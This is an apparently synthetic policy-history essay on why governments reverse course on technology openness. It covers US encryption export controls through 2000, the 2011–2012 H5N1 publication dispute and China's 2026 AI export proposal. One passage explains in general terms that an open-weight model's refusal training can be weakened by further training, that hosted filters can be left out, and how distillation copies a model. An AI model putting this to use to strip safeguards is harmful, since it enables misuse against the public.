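# Why governments reverse course on technology openness, and what triggers the reversals

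## What a reversal is, and why policies change suddenly

In January 2000 the United States lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it. A Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), let companies sell encryption of any strength to private buyers in almost every country. In October 2026 China moved the other way when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Less than two years earlier, cheap and capable Chinese models had begun to win users abroad. Why do governments change course like this, what triggers the change, and could an observer have predicted it?

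Openness is a policy that lets a technology, its products or its research results spread without prior permission from the state. A reversal happens when a government switches from an open policy on a technology to a restrictive one, or the other way round, within a few years. Few policies are absolute, so the test is whether the default changes. The 2000 rule kept its restrictions on seven states that Washington classed as supporters of terrorism, and most AI technologies would remain freely exportable under the Chinese draft. A change in paperwork alone does not count. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved certain encryption products from the weapons list to the civilian goods list, but attached new national security controls to them.

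An underlying pressure is a slow change that makes the existing policy harder to sustain. Examples are rising capability and foreign availability, which means that buyers can get a controlled technology from suppliers in other countries, so domestic sellers lose business and the control protects little. A trigger is the event to which a historian can trace officials' decision to reverse the policy. A signal is something observable beforehand that raises the probability of a reversal. The same event can be both a signal and a trigger, but observers can identify it as a trigger only after the decision.

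An instrument is a legal or administrative tool that a government uses to restrict or release technology, such as a licence, a funding condition or a fine. Much of the history concerns export controls, which are rules that require a state licence before a good, software or technical knowledge may go abroad. One American instrument is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Governments use these tools most readily when a technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses.

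The freedom at stake differs from one technology to the next. For encryption, it was the freedom to sell and send a product abroad. For virus research after 2011, when laboratories had made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals, it was the freedom to publish the results and to do the work with public money. For Chinese internet companies, it was the freedom to do business, including raising capital and adding customers, with little interference. For AI developers, it is the freedom to release a model's weights. A government can be open in one of these senses and closed in another, and official language is a poor guide. Officials and experts in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) presented the October controls as consistent with "high-level openness". A better test is whether anyone now needs permission who did not need it before.

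### Open weights and distillation

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, a program feeds the model text or images, compares its output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this until the output improves. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and the necessary software and hardware can run the model.

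Many developers keep that file on their own servers. Customers reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer gives up all of those powers on release. Copies are identical to the original and cost almost nothing to make, and nobody has a list of who holds them. The developer can take down the download page, but copies on other people's machines keep working. A licence can forbid certain uses, but enforcing it requires an identifiable offender and a court willing to act.

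Safeguards have the same weakness. A model refuses dangerous requests largely because its developer trained it to, and the effects of that training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned. Someone else can weaken the refusals through further training, usually with far less effort than the original training took. Developers of hosted models also run separate filters on requests and answers, but a person who runs the model privately can leave these out.

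Timing matters because a government can restrict the next release of a technology but has almost no control over the last one. China's draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. While the draft was still pending, the Chinese developer Z.ai put the weights of its GLM-5.3 model online, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). American officials accepted something similar in 2000 for encryption source code, the human-readable text of a program. A publisher of freely usable code had to tell the government the web address once, but did not have to screen the people who downloaded it. An internet platform is much easier to restrict, since its offices, staff and bank accounts stay where a regulator can find them.

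Keeping the weights secret does not fully contain a model either, because other developers can copy its abilities through distillation. They send the model a large number of questions, collect the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. Ordinary customer access is enough for this, though the owner of a hosted model can look for suspicious bulk use and cut it off. No owner can do that with an open-weight model, and the copier can also read the probability that the model assigned to every possible next word, which carries more information than the chosen words alone. A rule on releasing weights would not stop distillation through an API, so a government that worries about both open weights and distillation needs more than one policy.

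### Why policy change comes in bursts

Political scientists have studied sudden policy change for decades, mostly in areas such as budgets, health care and oil spills. Three explanations are widely used, and they differ on what an observer should watch.

In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Frank Baumgartner, Bryan Jones and colleagues (2006) start from the scarcity of attention. In their account, governments leave most issues to small communities of specialists in agencies, legislative committees and interest groups. As long as outsiders accept the specialists' picture of an issue, pressure for change dissipates and policy moves in small steps. Congress and the president can handle only a few issues at a time. An issue usually reaches them because new participants have begun to describe it differently, and these newcomers often overwhelm the specialists who were in charge. Civilian nuclear power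 is one of their American examples. Its specialists held control while the public associated reactors with economic progress and technical expertise, and began to lose it when opponents raised concerns about danger and environmental damage.

This pattern is called punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Baumgartner and colleagues found evidence for it in the yearly percentage changes in sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. There were more tiny changes, more enormous ones and fewer moderate ones than in a bell curve. Researchers found the same pattern in British, Danish, German, French and Belgian budgets. The proposed cause is friction. Information reaches a government all the time, but noticing it, agreeing on what it means and getting a decision through the institutions all take effort, so pressure builds until it forces a large change.

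Baumgartner and colleagues compare sudden policy changes to earthquakes. The comparison implies that a large change can follow either a major event or a minor one, and that a long quiet period is no evidence that a policy will last. They concede that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". An expert might recognise that pressure for change is high but be unable to predict the year it will come.

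It is unclear how far this theory applies to China. Baumgartner and colleagues consider it "particularly apt for relatively open democracies", where a group that loses in one place can try again in a court, a committee or a state capital. The French budget figures suggest that limited attention matters in centralised systems too. A leadership that can overrule its ministries faces less friction, so it might make smaller and more frequent corrections, or it might just make abrupt changes faster. One study that Baumgartner and colleagues cite found milder budget jumps in American states with stronger chief executives, but that is weak evidence about how Beijing would behave.

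John Kingdon explained major policy change largely by coincidence in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, for which he interviewed people in American health and transport policy. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises his view that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Attention jumps from one problem to another. Researchers, officials and lobbyists slowly revise proposals until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Politics shifts with elections, changes of government and the national mood. A major change needs all three to come together during a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them.

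Attention shifts faster than policy can be drafted, so the winning proposal often predates the crisis and may have been written for a different problem. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a favoured solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Zahariadis later compared privatisation in Britain, France and Germany and found the same basic process with different details. Technical feasibility was less of an obstacle in British telecoms than in rail, and the German policy window was linked to reunification.

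If Kingdon is right, a reversal should come quickly where a finished proposal and a willing government already exist, and late or never where either is missing. Observers can therefore look for early signs in the drafts in circulation and changes in who holds office. But the framework is loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and they acknowledge the criticism that its users share a vocabulary but not definitions. It is also hard to tell whether a policy window went unused or never opened.

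Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea of the "focusing event" enough that researchers could count instances. In *After Disaster*, he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines focusing events as sudden and relatively rare events that do harm, or reveal possible harm, to a definable place or group, and that officials and the public learn about at virtually the same time (restated in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska fits this definition well. Birkland recounts that it ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings seize attention but do not often lead to policy change.

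On Birkland's account, the trigger should be easy to name and the policy change should follow soon after; he looked for effects in the two years after an event. This account fits slow problems poorly. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that even COVID-19 did not meet the definition of a focusing event, despite its profound effect on Congress and the news media, because it was not sudden, experts had expected it, and it was not confined to one place. Growth in AI capability looks more like the pandemic than the oil spill because it comes release by release, although a single serious misuse could still be the sudden event.

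In the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) describes his own theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that researchers judge how much an event mattered by what followed. He therefore speaks only of "potential" focusing events and grants that an event may change nothing. Research cited by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, and that experience with a problem has to accumulate first.

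A single case can often fit all of these accounts, but the documents sometimes support one more than the others. A detailed proposal written before the event supports Kingdon's account. Baumgartner and Jones's account fits better if the event was much smaller than earlier ones that changed nothing, and hearings and press coverage had been growing for years. Birkland's fits best if a visible disaster broke a deadlock within months.

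### Seven questions for each case

Comparing cases this way requires the same information about each of them.

1. What was the policy before? Without this, a tightening of old rules can pass for a reversal.
2. What underlying pressure had built up, and for how long?
3. What was the trigger? Officials' stated reasons are evidence here, but they may leave out the motives that mattered most.
4. Who decided? Baumgartner and Jones would expect large changes to come from national leaders, and small ones from the specialists who normally run the field.
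5. Which instrument did the government use, and did it exist already or need a new law?
6. How long was the delay? The count has to separate the announcement from the binding rule. In the encryption case the White House announced its new approach on 16 September 1999, and the rule took effect four months later.
7. Did the change last? New institutions can lock a policy in after attention has moved on, and a restriction without them may fade.

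Encryption, bird flu research and Chinese internet platforms are worth studying because a reversal happened in each. Such cases can show how reversals unfold, which instruments governments prefer and how long the steps take, but no amount of detail about them can show how often shocks lead to reversals. A trigger can be found for every one of them, because some event will have happened shortly before any decision. Forecasting reversals requires a base rate, which is the share of comparable shocks that led to one. The count therefore has to include shocks after which governments left their policy alone.

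## Encryption exports, 1976 to 2000: from munition to ordinary product

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a way for strangers to exchange secret messages. Until then, both sides had to agree safely beforehand on a shared key, the string of digits that determines how a cipher scrambles a message. Their method, public-key cryptography, gives each person two keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. This is how a shopper can send a card number to a website she has never used before. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher developed by IBM, to protect its own unclassified data. Academic papers and conferences multiplied in a field that had belonged almost entirely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

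The NSA first sought control over the research. As Diffie and Landau (2000) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the agency hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication. The committee proposed only that authors could submit their papers to the NSA voluntarily. (Diffie is the co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and both authors worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, so theirs is a history by people who took industry's side.)

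The government had more power over products. The US Munitions List, the State Department's register of military goods, covered almost all encryption, whatever its purpose. Exporters needed an individual licence, which could take weeks or months to get. The licence had to name the product and the customer, but software companies sold through dealers and often did not know who their final customers were. The munitions law, unlike the law on civilian goods, did not require officials to consider whether comparable products were available abroad.

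No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but the export rules had much the same effect. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive, and it made clear to foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value the controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad.

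### How much protection a longer key gives

The first concession to industry came in 1992. The NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If a cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until the message makes sense. On average, this brute-force search succeeds after half the keys. Each added bit doubles the number of keys, so searching for a 56-bit DES key takes 65,536 times as much work as searching for a 40-bit key.

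Diffie and Landau estimate that a 1992 personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in about a month. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine that could test roughly 90 billion DES keys a second. The table applies both speeds to the key lengths the negotiators argued about, assuming that each key takes equally long to test.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all, 1992 personal computer | Time to try them all, 1998 EFF machine |
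|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 month | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 5,500 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.4 million years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.6 × 10^25 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

The 40-bit limit gave customers very little protection, because a month's secrecy is too short for a product plan, let alone a personnel file. The limit did not suit the NSA either. Its interception equipment has a fraction of a second to sort messages worth recording from the rest, and it cannot do that when they are encrypted. The agency can record everything that looks encrypted if few people use encryption, but it runs out of storage if many do, even if the encryption is weak.

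Officials also hoped that key length would separate civilian from military products, as calibre separates a hunting rifle from artillery. It could not, because a cipher strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is strong enough for a top-secret message.

### Clipper and PGP

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a different bargain, in which everyone could have strong encryption provided that the government could get a spare key. Government engineers built the Clipper chip, mainly for telephones, around an 80-bit cipher. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a new key for that call, and the chip transmitted this call key encrypted with its permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could combine the two halves to rebuild the permanent key, recover the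 call key and listen. This arrangement is known as key escrow, though officials later preferred "key recovery" after the first name had acquired a bad reputation.

The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but few buyers chose it. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could make the chip send a bogus version of the scrambled call key, which prevented the police from decrypting the call. Clipper's commercial problem was at least as serious, since foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone when the US government held a copy of its key.

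Meanwhile Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, had shown how hard free software was to control. He wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies appeared on the internet in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a licence, and a grand jury in San Jose heard evidence. The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason.

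During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not object. Diffie and Landau suspect this was connected to the decision not to prosecute, since a prosecution over the electronic version would have been awkward if the government could not restrict the same text as a book. The government still treated the two forms differently in another case. When Philip Karn applied to export encryption code, the State Department let him send a book containing it but not a diskette with the same code, and a federal court in Washington initially sided with the department.

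### The 1996 compromise

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy as a whole. Thirteen of the study committee's sixteen members received security clearances, many had served in government, and critics of the administration expected them to endorse its position. Instead, the committee's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), argued that the government should encourage wide use of encryption. According to Tech Monitor, its main recommendations were that products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, that the threshold should rise as technology improved, and that the government should not push key escrow aggressively. The committee wanted to relax export controls step by step but did not recommend abolishing them. The administration did not take up the advice at the time.

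In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The same order, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), defended the controls by declaring that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that officials could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without exposing secrets. A federal judge in California had ruled earlier that year that source code was speech, but the order declared that the government controlled encryption software for what it did, regardless of any information it conveyed.

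The well-known 56-bit allowance is in the Commerce Department's rule of 30 December 1996, which carried out the order. A manufacturer could export ordinary 56-bit products for two years if it promised to develop products with key recovery, which the rule defined as letting officials with legal authority read a message without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The manufacturer had to submit a business plan with milestones, and the permission lapsed every six months unless officials were satisfied with its progress. Products that already had key recovery could be exported at any key length if officials approved whoever would hold the keys. The Justice Department gained a vote on licences. Source code printed in a book stayed outside the controls, but the same code on a disk or on the internet was controlled.

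Like Clipper, this policy traded freedom for government access, and it hurt the companies it was supposed to help. A Commerce Department advisory panel reported in September 1998 that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American products had a back door for Washington. The administration gave up the trade that month, after what the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) described as months of intensive talks with industry, police and privacy groups. It let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, and it allowed stronger encryption for insurers, health organisations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. Vice President Gore announced the changes on 16 September and called for another review in a year.

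### The pressures of 1998 and 1999

By then a 56-bit key was no longer a serious obstacle. In July 1998 the EFF's machine, which cost less than $250,000, had found a DES key in 56 hours. In January 1999 the EFF and volunteers, using the spare time of some 100,000 computers, repeated the search in less than a day. The administration had freed 56-bit keys for export two months after a small non-profit showed how to break them. Customers abroad were already asking for 128-bit keys, which cost them no more.

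The government's diplomacy seemed to be going better. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on limits for encryption. Its members had previously exempted software on general sale, however strong its encryption. Now they would exempt such products only up to 64 bits, and each government would review stronger ones under its own laws. If the other members had applied these limits strictly, American companies would have lost their main complaint, that their competitors faced looser rules.

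The agreement left each government free to decide how strict to be, and European policy was moving toward looser controls. In January 1999 France, which had some of the tightest domestic restrictions in western Europe, announced that its citizens could freely use keys of up to 128 bits, up from 40. That April a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American and British network for intercepting commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that its purpose was industrial espionage, which gave them another reason to want strong encryption from non-American suppliers.

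In June 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues at George Washington University identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997 (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999). At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, and found foreign companies citing the weakness and red tape of American products in their advertising. They also cited the advisory panel's example of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Encryption made up at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, but the company had used this advantage to win half of the European market for internet banking software.

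The 1999 survey by Hoffman and colleagues is good evidence that the controls were not keeping strong encryption from foreigners. It is weaker evidence of lost sales, because it counted products and did not measure how many each company sold. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that wanted the controls lifted, paid for part of the work. An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American companies still dominated the world software market, but also that foreign products labelled as strong could win customers even when they were less secure than claimed. Hoffman's university describes the 1999 survey as "arguably leading to changes in that regime", and a stronger claim about its influence would be hard to prove.

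#### Bernstein v. United States

The constitutional challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, who had devised an encryption method as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that his academic paper, his source code and his plain-English instructions were all munitions. He sued, won in the district court, and amended his complaint when the Commerce Department took over the controls.

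On 6 May 1999, two of three Ninth Circuit judges upheld Bernstein's victory in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that the constitution's protection of free speech covers source code because cryptographers use it to express exact ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. She rejected the government's argument that source code's ability to run a computer removes that protection. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, which Fletcher found the rules lacked. Officials could refuse a licence on the vague ground of national security or foreign policy interests, cases that reached the president had no time limit, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

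The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not treat all software as speech, and it left open whether better-drafted licensing rules might survive. Judge Bright, who supplied the second vote, agreed that source code also had a functional side and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. But Fletcher refused to rewrite the regulations line by line, which left in place a district court judgment that covered encryption products as well as source code. The courts had suspended that judgment during the appeal, so the old rules still applied for the time being. Other judges disagreed with her, and a federal court in Ohio had upheld the controls in 1998.

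#### The SAFE Act

Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act in February 1999. It would have ended most licensing of civilian encryption after a single 15-day review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the bill began with 204 co-sponsors and eventually had 258, a majority of the 435 House members. Five House committees approved versions of it that year, the first in April. The versions from the armed services and intelligence committees would have allowed strict controls to continue, and the Rules Committee was to choose which one the full House would debate. In the Senate, John McCain's milder bill had seven co-sponsors.

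The administration threatened to veto the SAFE Act. To override a veto, the House needs two-thirds of the votes cast, which is 290 if every member votes. The bill had 258 co-sponsors, 32 short of that, and the Senate was more hostile to it.

### The announcement and the rule

On 16 September 1999, a year to the day after Gore's announcement, officials told reporters at the White House that companies could soon export encryption of any strength to almost any private customer. Companies would submit each product once for a technical review and report afterwards on exports of the stronger ones. Exporters would still need a licence to sell to foreign governments unless the product was an ordinary retail one. Clinton also sent Congress a bill that would protect keys people left with outside companies, let police keep their code-breaking methods secret in court, and fund a technical centre at the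 FBI.

The officials were reluctant to call this a retreat. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Attorney General Janet Reno said in her prepared remarks that the plan "substantially relaxes export controls", but when a reporter asked a few minutes later whether she considered it a relaxation, she said no. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it "a very different approach" and insisted that the military and the intelligence agencies had written the first draft. He argued that the old rules, which varied by country, industry and key length, were so complicated that they caused mistakes and security risks, and he denied that market forces or corporate pressure lay behind the change.

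Reno was franker, admitting that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result. She had still been warning Congress about this danger in July.

The administration aimed to publish the rule by 15 December. Companies and privacy groups criticised the draft, so officials missed the date and loosened several provisions before issuing the rule on 14 January 2000. One change concerned source code, which since 1996 had counted as an export when published on the internet. The new rule required only a single notice to the government for code that others could use in commercial products without paying a fee. The Bureau of Export Administration said this was partly to take account of the "open source" approach, in which programmers share their code and improve each other's work. Posting the code where anyone could download it would not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden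 country, and foreign companies could build products from it without an American review.

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew its May opinion in his favour, so it no longer had any force as precedent. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told him that the new rules allowed him to put his code on his website, and in April the court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question. Bernstein went on suing, arguing that even the new rules were too burdensome, but the government had avoided a Supreme Court ruling.

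### Which explanation fits

All of the pressures pushed towards release, so any of them could be presented as the cause, but timing helps to separate them. In September 1998, Gore called for a review within a year. This was before Wassenaar, the French decision, the university survey, the appeal ruling and the 1999 SAFE bill, so the date of the announcement is not evidence that any of them triggered it. They could only have affected what the review decided, and a similar review in 1998 had produced a much smaller step.

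**Foreign availability and lost sales** explain why the government loosened controls better than they explain the timing. Earlier surveys by some of the same researchers went back to 1993, and the December 1997 one already listed 656 foreign products. Clinton had ruled in 1996 that foreign availability need not affect policy. In 1999 Commerce Secretary William Daley spoke of taking "technological advances and market changes into account", and Steinberg said the strategy would let industry compete with foreign rivals. These statements make Hamre's denial hard to take at face value. Diffie and Landau add that the internet created demand for encryption while making software harder to contain. Programmers around the world could add encryption to a free operating system after it had left the United States.

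The courts probably had more influence on the January rule than on the September decision. In September, Bernstein had won only on source code, and the judges might have accepted a narrower licensing scheme with deadlines and appeals. The government was also about to get its rehearing. The January rule's exception for source code, however, closely matched the point in dispute and allowed the government to argue that the case was moot. Diffie and Landau believe that officials feared a Supreme Court defeat on prior restraint.

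Pressure from **Congress** fits the timing of the 1999 change best. In Diffie and Landau's account, the administration gave in when the SAFE Act was about to reach the House floor, and so avoided "the loss of control that a change in the law would have produced". Hamre complained at the briefing about continuing pressure for legislation and asked for help against it. The usual objection, that the bill could not have become law, weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. McCullagh's *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, published in Wired News the day after the briefing, pointed to the promised veto and to how easily senators could block the bill. But a president may well prefer to concede on his own terms rather than veto a bill that most of the House supports, especially a year before an election.

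The election is the weakest of the political explanations. Gore, who was running for president, wanted Silicon Valley's support and happened to be there on the day of the announcement. But McCullagh noted that technology executives cared more about other issues, such as internet taxes and liability for the Y2K bug. Reno could recall only about two meetings with Gore on the subject. Nobody has produced a document that ties the decision to the campaign.

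**The NSA may have had other ways to read encrypted messages.** McCullagh pointed to the provision that would have let prosecutors hide how they had decrypted evidence. He suggested that the agencies expected to exploit flaws in commercial software, which would work whatever the key length. More speculatively, he reported the suspicion that officials would use the technical review to press companies for back doors. Hamre said that the Pentagon would need a large research programme and new tools, some of which he could not discuss. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed that the NSA later spent heavily on defeating commercial encryption. They do not show that the expectation of doing so persuaded the agency to accept looser export controls in 1999.

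Two further reasons make the Pentagon's support more credible. It depended on commercial computers, and the export rules discouraged companies from building good security into them. The controls that survived also covered much of what mattered most to the NSA. Exporters still needed licences to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and equipment for protecting national communications networks did not count as retail. Diffie and Landau think the intelligence agencies had also lost enthusiasm for the old policy as its justification shifted to crime. Police wanted access to particular suspects' messages through court orders, which did little for bulk interception abroad.

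Most likely, foreign competition and the failure of key recovery had made the old policy hard to defend by 1998, and the threat of legislation turned what would have been another small adjustment into a reversal. No disaster or scandal triggered it. An observer in early 1999 could have seen nearly all the evidence, including the date of the next review, but would have found it harder to predict how far the administration would go.

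### Who decided, and whether it lasted

The decision came from the top of the government. Steinberg and John Podesta, the president's chief of staff, led a two-year process that brought together the Pentagon, the NSA and the Justice and Commerce departments, and three cabinet members and the budget director signed the strategy. The NSA had dominated the policy for decades, but by 1999 it was one of several agencies shaping it, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's view that specialists lose control once an issue attracts wider attention. The other theories fit less well. The National Research Council had made a proposal three years earlier, as Kingdon would expect, but the administration went well beyond it.

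The Commerce Department loosened the controls by regulation, without a new law. It could do so because Clinton had used emergency powers to keep the export rules in force after the Export Administration Act, the usual basis for controls on civilian goods, expired in 1994. The department could have tightened the controls again in the same way. Hamre had called all three parts of the strategy essential, but the export rule took effect without one of them, a bill on police access that Congress never passed.

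The delay before the binding rule was four months counted from the announcement, about three and a half years from the National Research Council's report, and almost eight years from the 40-bit deal.

The relaxation of encryption export controls has lasted. In mid-2000 the European Union freed encryption trade among its members and several close partners, and the United States followed within weeks. By October the Bureau of Export Administration had removed the 30-day waiting period and the separate treatment of government customers for exports to the EU and eight other countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but he found no support in Congress or the Bush administration and dropped the idea within weeks.

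## The bird flu papers and the pauses in research funding, 2011 to 2026

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 was devastating bird populations. It seldom infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. It had not caused a pandemic because it did not pass from one person to another. Influenza researchers use ferrets as a substitute for humans, so the experiment suggested that the virus could become able to spread between people.

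Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately obtained a similar result with a less dangerous virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. Fouchier's group submitted its paper, with Sander Herfst as first author, to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group submitted its paper, with Masaki Imai as first author, to *Nature*.

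Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals in this way. Health officials might use the findings to spot dangerous changes in wild viruses, but others might use them to make the virus. Governments had left such work almost entirely open, and researchers could do it with public money and publish what they found. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project because of dual-use risk after they had been submitted. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the United States had no general policy on research that might create a pandemic virus.

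### The advice to withhold the methods

The manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on legitimate research that others could misuse. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish both papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. NIH (2012) explained that the details could help "those who might wish to do harm". According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's secondary concern was accidents in other laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

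The board had no power to compel anyone, but NIH agreed with its advice and the journals held the papers back for about four months. Officials were responding to the content of two unpublished manuscripts, and perhaps also to the way Fouchier had described his own. There had been no accident or attack, and no new government had taken office. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Fouchier told the Malta audience that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid", and the speech caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and the United States.

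In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day halt to research that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. No government ordered the halt. The scientists defended the work as safe and important but acknowledged the intense public debate about it. They extended the halt to a year, until they judged that some countries had suitable rules in place and others were close.

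### Why the board changed its mind

Withholding the methods made sense only if there was a way to pass them to people with a good reason to see them, such as health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought experts to Geneva to discuss the two studies, and the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their results. Afterwards 22 scientists and public health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). Also in February, Fouchier told an open meeting that his virus spread less easily and caused less serious disease than the first press reports had suggested, MDedge reported.

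A few days after the Geneva meeting, US officials asked the board to review revised manuscripts. The board met behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March, questioned both authors and heard a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

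The majority gave its reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New information about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild suggested that surveillance teams could use the findings. Members also feared that other countries would accuse the United States of withholding important public health information and would cooperate less on influenza.

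Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said the board had learned that it "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international channel for sharing the details and no agency wanted to run one.

The two votes help to separate these reasons. The lack of a channel and the worry about foreign partners applied equally to both papers, so the votes would have been the same if those two points had settled the matter for everyone. Six members judged Fouchier's paper more dangerous and objected only to it, so evidence about the viruses mattered at least to them. The main reason for the other twelve is less clear, since the board's report puts the reduced danger first and Berns emphasised the logistics.

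The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted its benefits. Wild viruses might not evolve along the path the laboratory had found, so attention to these mutations could distract surveillance teams from more important ones. In any case, they thought existing surveillance was too weak to detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

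Michael Osterholm, who had voted against the Fouchier paper, went further in a letter to NIH that leaked in April. He wrote that the agenda and the choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", as Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. He did not allege a sinister motive. CIDRAP, the research centre Osterholm directs, gave more detail in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He complained that the experts who assessed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody from front-line bird flu control spoke. He also called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, and said the board had "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

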